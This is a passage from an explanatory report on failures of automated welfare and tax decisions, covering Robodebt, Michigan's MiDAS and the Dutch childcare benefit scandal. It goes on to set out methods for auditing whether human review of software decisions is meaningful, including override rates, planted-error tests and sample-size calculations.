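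A department can also avoid a ruling by settling with the claimant first. Kyrou accepted this, but pointed out that the president could still alert ministers and the Administrative Review Council, which the same reform revived. The council works slowly, however, and according to its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026), it was still finalising its report on social security appeals more than a year after it began the inquiry. Its August 2025 issues paper noted that the benefits agency published no figures on internal reviews, so outsiders could not see how many people dropped out before reaching the tribunal.

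### MiDAS: accusations that people learned of too late

Michigan's unemployment agency made a very similar mistake with averages, but accused people of fraud as a result. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first ten weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the last three. His wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so he appears to have worked during the three weeks for which he truthfully reported no wages. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could issue a fraud finding without an official's involvement. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the agency fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars.

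People who managed to appeal usually cleared their names. State auditors found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditors also found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17 adds that the agency explained the accusations poorly. Claimants who later sued said it had sent questions to online accounts they no longer used. People who had returned to work had little reason to check those accounts.

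MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state rechecked some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud determinations were wrong. A member of Congress then called for a review of every automated finding. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the 28,000 cases under review and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% of those rechecked. The two rates come from different sets of cases, so neither is the error rate for all 53,633.

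Averaging wages over a quarter accounted for 72% of those reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, so the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have worked while claiming benefits. Reversing the findings was still right, because a state that accuses someone of fraud has to prove it.

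In Michigan, the first recheck found almost the same proportion of errors as the appeals had, although appeal results can exaggerate how many decisions are wrong. The agency could have found this out much sooner if it had taken the appeal results seriously and checked a few hundred unchallenged files.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left such decisions to trained staff. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The refunds did not make up for what people went through without the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action begun in 2015, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages from it. The Michigan Supreme Court largely rejected the first argument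 in 2019 and rejected the second in 2022. The state then agreed to the $20 million settlement that Dedyaev mentions. Dale (2023), the agency's director, wrote that work had begun in 2022 on a $78 million replacement for the system.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal: a harsh rule

Dutch officials could demand a ruinous sum from a family even when they had all the facts right. The childcare benefit covered part of a family's costs, and the parents had to pay the rest. Under what became known as the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had paid slightly too little could lose the whole benefit.

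Suppose childcare costs a mother €12,000 a year. She receives €10,000 in benefit and should pay €2,000 herself, but pays only €1,500. Under "all or nothing" she has to repay the full €10,000, which is 20 times the missing €500. A proportionate calculation would apply the same percentage of support to the €11,500 she and the state paid. Her benefit would be €9,583, and she would have to repay €417.

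The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), explains why nobody softened these demands. The benefit law had no hardship clause, although the student grants office has one. The tax authority handled the benefit as a mass process and too readily treated mistakes as fraud. It also refused payment plans to parents it judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence, so they had to repay the whole sum at once.

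The courts could have protected parents, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the approach until October 2019. It then accepted proportionate repayment under the same law. The inquiry found that the courts had helped apply the law more ruthlessly than its text required.

This makes the case harder to classify. As officials and judges read the law before October 2019, parents needed an exception that nobody had the power to grant. On the later reading, parents needed a correction, because the authority had been misapplying the law all along. When a rule produces results this harsh, someone should check whether the agency has read it correctly before concluding that only Parliament can help.

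The government had plenty of warning. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry called full repayment a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government regarded this as an isolated problem it had already solved. According to NL Times (2020), the inquiry found that Eric Wiebes, a member of the government at the finance ministry, had known about the disproportionate consequences since August 2017.

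When the Council of State apologised in 2021, its administrative law chairman said the court "took a strict line for too long" (Dutch News, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*, 2021). A later inquiry found that the court had kept approving the approach even after the disastrous consequences were known (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

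### What the law did and what the software did

Algorithms were only part of the Dutch scandal. The tax authority used risk profiles that included nationality to choose whom to check. The parliamentary inquiry did not cover these profiles because they were the responsibility of the Dutch data protection authority, which found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The software affected which parents were checked, and the rule determined how much they then had to repay. Fixing one would not have fixed the other, as an invented example shows. In each of two groups, 1,000 parents have made the same €500 mistake as the mother above. With biased selection, the authority checks 200 parents in group A and 40 in group B. With equal selection, it checks 120 in each.

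| Selection | Repayment | Group A repays | Group B repays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Full | €2,000,000 | €400,000 | €2,400,000 |
| Equal | Full | €1,200,000 | €1,200,000 | €2,400,000 |
| Biased | Proportionate | €83,000 | €17,000 | €100,000 |
| Equal | Proportionate | €50,000 | €50,000 | €100,000 |

Equal selection removes the discrimination but leaves the total unchanged. Proportionate repayment cuts the total by 96%, but group A still repays five times as much as group B. The table leaves out parents who had made no mistake. In its group investigations, the tax authority accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents, who had no means of redress.

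*Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (Dutch News, 2021) reports that Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the data protection authority, accused the Council of State of never noticing that its cases largely concerned people with dual nationality. A judge with one file can easily miss such a pattern. A court that hears many appeals about the same benefit could look for it, but only if someone is assigned to compare the cases.

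It has also been hard to compensate the right people, and identifying them gets harder the longer an agency waits to repair a fault. More than 68,000 people came forward as victims. In June, NL Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly.

### How one ruling can reach everyone else

The table compares the three cases.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
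|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | Unlawful averaging | Fraud findings that often relied on averages | Full repayment for small mistakes |
| What people needed | Correction | Correction | An exception, or a milder reading of the law |
| Who could change a result | Tribunal members | Judges who heard appeals | Courts, which thought the law forbade it |
| Why the fault continued | The department neither followed the rulings nor contested them | Many people could not appeal in time | The highest court upheld the rule |
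| When it stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |

A correction can help other people only if the reviewer says what kind of mistake was made. If a tribunal cancels Mia's debt because her payslips show no earnings, the ruling helps only her, but if it does so because an average cannot prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight, everyone with an averaged debt has the same argument. Carney's ruling was of the second kind, but it failed to help others because nobody outside the case learned of it and nothing forced the department to respond.

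Publication solves only the first of those problems. The Royal Commission also wanted the benefits agency to identify significant rulings and alert senior officials to them. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses a case over its method either to appeal within, say, 28 days or to stop using the method. Robodebt claimed money from an average of about 1,900 people a week over its life, so even a 28-day wait could bring claims against more than 7,000 more people. The agency should also stop collecting disputed debts during that period.

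One mistaken tribunal member could halt a lawful debt scheme, but the agency would lose only time, because it could still collect the money after winning its appeal. A family that pays a false debt may miss its rent before the error is corrected. The case for pausing a scheme is weaker when a pause would put other people in danger, as it might with safety permits.

None of this would have helped people in Michigan who missed the deadline, because their cases produced no rulings to publish. Agencies there would have needed to test unchallenged decisions themselves. Agencies can use a jump in the success rate of appeals to choose which decisions to test. According to the issues paper, the Australian tribunal changed 26% of the social security payment decisions it received in 2022–23 and 49% in 2023–24, when it made a number of decisions about another unlawful way of dividing people's income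 between fortnights.

An exception that waives one mother's debt because of her circumstances does not help parents in different circumstances. But if officials keep waiving debts that arose from small missed payments, the rule itself is at fault, and ministers and legislators need to know.

Before October 2019, Dutch tax officials read the law as allowing no exceptions, so the tax authority had no exceptions from which to learn that the rule was too harsh. It recorded cases of hardship as appeals that parents had lost. An agency without a hardship clause could ask its reviewers to mark every decision they uphold but consider unreasonably harsh, and send those cases to the ministry each quarter. The Dutch parents would still have lost their appeals, but the ministry could not have mistaken those losses for proof that the rule was working.

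## Checking that the human role is real

Any agency can put an official's name on every decision its software produces. The name shows that somebody approved the decision, but an auditor, ombudsman or legislator also has to find out whether that official could have changed it and whether officials in that job ever change decisions.

### What regulators count as human involvement

Under EU guidelines from 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an official routinely apply the software's output. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes these guidelines in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

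Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more specific. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person reviewing a decision should be able to influence it and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. They have to do this in every case, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how. An agency that checks only one file in twenty therefore can't describe the other nineteen as human decisions. The ICO has been consulting on the draft since March 2026, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

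The draft guidance may not cover simple programs. The ICO does not regard software as making a decision when it only applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, so an agency could argue that the program applying Anna's income limit is outside the guidance. An auditor should still ask who checks that program, because a wrong income figure harms Anna just as much under a simple rule as under a complex one.

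According to the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an official's review may not be meaningful if the official cannot consider individual circumstances or further information from the citizen. Time pressure or a confusing system can also turn a nominally human decision back into an automated one.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends presuming that decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Like Green's proposal, this puts the burden of proof on the agency.

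### The evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What to request | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The provision that lets this official change a result, and on what grounds | The agency can cite only a job description or a button on the screen |
| Minutes per case | Staff hours, case numbers and times from the software's log | Officials approve results faster than anyone could read the file |
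| Access to the file | A demonstration at an official's own desk | The official sees a score but not the documents behind it |
| Overrides | Rates by office and group of claimants, with corrections and exceptions counted separately | An office never overrides, or changes mostly favour one group |
| Reasons | A random sample of the reasons officials recorded | The same sentence appears in every file |
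| Appeals | Outcomes for results that an official had approved | Tribunals keep correcting the same error |
| Changes to the system | A dated list of repairs and the cases that prompted them | Staff report the same fault year after year |

An auditor can calculate the average time per case without relying on the agency's policy. If ten officials each work seven hours a day and together approve 1,400 results a day, they have an average of three minutes for each. The software's log gives more detail, but its times can mislead because an official may leave a file open over lunch or settle an easy case quickly. Comparing easy and difficult files is more informative. An official who is using their judgement should take longer over contradictory payslips than over a complete and consistent record.

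Auditors should also interview staff without their managers present. The EDPS reports that some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who looked only at the law and the software would have concluded that counsellors were free to change a profile.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also covers much of this evidence. EU institutions fill in the checklist themselves, and the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance. An outside auditor can use its questions but needs to see the documents that support each ticked item.

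### What an override rate can show

Two hypothetical offices, North and South, each review 10,000 results from the same software. In each office, 350 results are wrong, and officials override 300 results, or 3% of the total.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results that officials correct | 280 | 35 |
| Correct results that officials change | 20 | 265 |
| Total overrides | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong results that officials accept | 70 | 315 |
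| Errors after review | 90 | 580 |

North's officials remove about three quarters of the errors, while South's increase the number from 350 to 580, so South would have done better without officials. A report that gave only the override rate would not show this difference, because the rate is the same in both offices.

The rate depends on three other quantities:

R = e × d + (1 − e) × f,

where R is the override rate, e is the share of results that are wrong, d is the share of wrong results that officials correct, and f is the share of correct results that they change. In both offices e is 3.5%. North has a d of 80% and an f of about 0.2%, while South has a d of 10% and an f of about 2.7%. Many other combinations would also give 3%.

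The override rate limits how many errors officials can have corrected. If they override 3% of results and a reliable sample shows that the software is wrong in 10% of cases, at least 7% stay wrong, however skilled the officials are. A sudden change in the rate is also worth investigating. A fall might mean that the agency has repaired the software, or that a manager has told staff to work faster.

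The table counts every change to a correct result as a mistake, which is fair only if officials may only correct errors. Under a hardship clause, some of South's 265 changes could be justified exceptions. If 200 of them were, South's officials would be poor at finding errors but good at recognising hardship, and they would need different training from careless officials. An auditor can judge this only if the agency records corrections and exceptions separately.

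If the auditor re-decided only the 300 overrides in each office, they would learn which changes were right but miss the 70 or 315 errors that officials accepted. The auditor therefore also needs to re-decide a random sample of accepted results.

### Testing officials directly

The EDPS recommends regularly adding simulated errors to officials' work and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. For example, an auditor could invent a claimant with Anna's duplicated payslip and check which officials notice. The EDPS limits such tests to situations where they neither harm officials' performance nor affect individuals. An auditor should therefore never put false information in a real person's file, and the software has to stop each test case before it sends a letter or a payment. Reviewing 80 test files at 20 minutes each also takes about 27 hours of officials' time that real claimants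 need.

Staff should know that tests take place but not which files are tests, and managers should not discipline anyone over a single result. The test will overestimate officials' skill if the planted errors are unusually obvious, or so frequent that people start looking for them. Using errors that tribunals have found makes the test more realistic. To test exceptions, the auditor needs a different kind of file, like Carla's, in which the software has applied the income limit correctly but the official can apply a hardship clause.

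**The same file for several officials.** For decisions with a high impact, the EDPS wants more than one person to oversee the case independently, and it wants organisations to document how often operators disagree. High agreement can be misleading. Suppose two officials each approve 90% of claims. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of files (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

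(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Officials who all copy the software will also agree with each other, so some of them should receive the file without its result. More people read the claimant's private information in this test, and the auditor should remove names where possible. For a live case, the agency has to settle beforehand which answer the claimant will get if the officials disagree.

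Officials decide a random sample of cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the software's answer, and the auditor compares their decisions with those of colleagues who saw it. If the colleagues make many more mistakes in the cases the software got wrong, they are relying on it too heavily. A random sample contains few such cases, only about 18 in 500 at the error rate in North and South. The auditor can add cases that tribunals have corrected, although these over-represent people who appeal.

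In the trial by Grimon and Mills, children had fewer injuries when child-protection teams could consult a score, so hiding a result in a live case could do harm. Testing on closed cases is safer, but if the test uncovers a wrongful refusal, the agency has to correct it. The agency should also decide in advance what to do about any overpayments it finds, or people will lose money because their cases were picked for an audit.

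**Who receives exceptions.** The auditor compares how often people in different groups request exceptions and how often those requests succeed. Groups with equal success rates can still receive exceptions at very different rates if one group rarely asks, so the sample should include refusals that nobody challenged. This test may require data on ethnicity or disability, which the agency might not be legally allowed to hold or use. An independent statistics body could link the records and return only totals, leaving out groups small enough for readers to identify someone.

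### How many cases a test needs

To compare two offices or groups, the auditor needs roughly this many cases from each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. Among accepted results, 0.72% are wrong at North and 3.25% at South, so the auditor needs about 475 files from each office.

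| Test | Difference to detect | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted results | 0.72% wrong in one office, 3.25% in the other | 475 per office |
| Planted errors | Officials find 80% in one office, 60% in the other | 80 per office |
| Wrong results, shown or hidden | Officials decide wrongly in 40% of cases when they see the result, 20% when they don't | 80 with the result, 80 without |
| Exceptions | 30% of requests succeed in one group, 20% in the other | 290 per group |
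| Exceptions, smaller gap | 30% against 25% | 1,250 per group |

These numbers are valid only if every case is independent, which is untrue when one official decides many of them. If each official handles 20 test files and the outcomes of one person's files have a correlation of 0.05, the auditor has to multiply the number of planted errors by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, which raises it from 80 to 156. Testing more officials on fewer files each is usually better.

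The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. A fixed percentage is a poor way to set a sample size, because precision depends mostly on the number of files checked. An agency that makes 300 decisions would check 30, and if it found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 9%. An agency that makes a million decisions would check 100,000, far more than it needs for most purposes. The EDPS also wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes, which matters when refusals are rare.

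### What regulators and public registers have found

The Dutch tax authority uses more than 100 automated tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention. In 2025 it told the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that people were involved after selection for more than three quarters of the tools. Almost 15% had no human involvement, and for a few the tax authority did not know. The regulator did not accept the first figure as proof that the involvement was meaningful, and told the tax authority to establish whether it was. It also did not treat the tools without human involvement as automatically unlawful, since a person is not always necessary if the decision has no significant effect. A September 2025 government letter published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) lists among the regulator's serious concerns that the tax authority sometimes lacked meaningful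 human involvement or could not yet demonstrate it.

The tax authority then drew up a plan to test its tools. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called the plan a positive development in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, but questioned its definition of meaningful involvement, which relied heavily on whether an official could judge that the software had been right to select a case. An official might do that well and still have no power over what happens to the taxpayer. The regulator wants the official to have the authority to determine, prevent or change the consequences. The tax authority aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026, and repairs will follow.

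Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) held group interviews with 11 other Dutch public bodies for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. Nearly all were similarly confident, describing human involvement as a given. One acknowledged that it can mean an official just initials a form and still does what the computer decides. At another, staff received no explanation of what the system had done. The researchers did not check how any of the tools worked in practice, and only 36 of the 86 bodies they approached completed their questionnaire.

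Some of these bodies had thought carefully about the problem. One had dropped a fixed script and let staff choose their next steps. Another hid the software's scores from its advisers so that they would approach each person with an open mind. Hiding the scores is in tension with the regulators' demand that officials understand the system, but an agency could meet both aims by training staff in how the tool works and showing them the score only after they have recorded a first view. The agency could then also see from its records how often the score changed their minds.

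In the UK, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, leaves out most of what an auditor needs. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal bodies. Government employees are the intended users of 86.3%. Many of these systems do tasks such as translation or document search, but others flag people or cases for attention. The entries describe what the software can do and how much time it saves, but rarely how officials learn to interpret its output or recognise its failures.

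The Canada Border Services Agency uses a search tool called SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review its matches, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a hint or an instruction to stop someone. The immigration department has used software called Chinook to process visa applications, but the register has no entry under that name. Das and colleagues note that the department may have described it under another name.

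Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote and did not observe officers' work, so a short entry does not prove that nobody reviews the results. Departments could easily make the entries more informative by stating who may change a result and on what legal basis, the average minutes spent per case, how often officials made corrections and exceptions, and when somebody last tested those officials. Departments should already have most of this information if the human role exists. An earlier study that Das and colleagues cite found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, so a legislature would probably have to require the new fields and check that departments fill them in.

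### Signs of failure and when to suspend a system

| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Officials approve results in seconds | Limit cases per official, or treat the decision as automated and provide the safeguards that this requires |
| Samples find errors, but nobody overrides | Check officials' authority and managers' instructions, then test with planted errors |
| Officials keep correcting the same error | Repair the software and search for earlier cases |
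| Officials often change correct results without good grounds | Train them, clarify the grounds and have a colleague approve changes |
| One group receives far more exceptions | Review refusals and look for people who never asked |
| Officials enter false facts to help someone | Create a lawful and visible way to make exceptions |

Removing the human is sometimes the honest remedy. Some of the bodies interviewed by Drouen and colleagues pointed out that an official who must follow a decision tree adds little to software that follows the same one, and that full automation can be fairer and less prone to error. Anna would lose nothing if the agency dropped a signature that could never have changed her result, as long as someone with real authority heard her objection.

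Staff need a way to raise the alarm without waiting for an audit. The EDPS recommends giving them the power to halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. It also advises organisations not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm until they have dealt with the risks. By that standard, a high rate of justified corrections is a reason to repair the software, even if the officials are doing excellent work.

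An agency should suspend a system at once if it has no legal basis for the decisions, or if tests show that officials miss serious errors and an appeal would come too late to undo the harm. In other cases, it can compare the cost of pausing with the cost of carrying on. Suppose software stops rent support for 200 tenants a week, and a sample suggests that 6% of these decisions are wrong. Over a four-week investigation, 48 tenants would wrongly lose their support. At the €10,000 of harm per tenant assumed earlier, that comes to €480,000. If the agency pauses instead, it pays the other 752 tenants for an average of two extra weeks. At €300 per tenant, this costs about €226,000, so the agency should pause.

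The agency need only suspend the harmful part. It can stop cutting off people's rent support while the software continues to approve new claims. For fire-safety permits, it would suspend approvals instead. Before the agency restarts the suspended part, an independent auditor should repeat the tests on new files, since staff may have learned to recognise the old ones.
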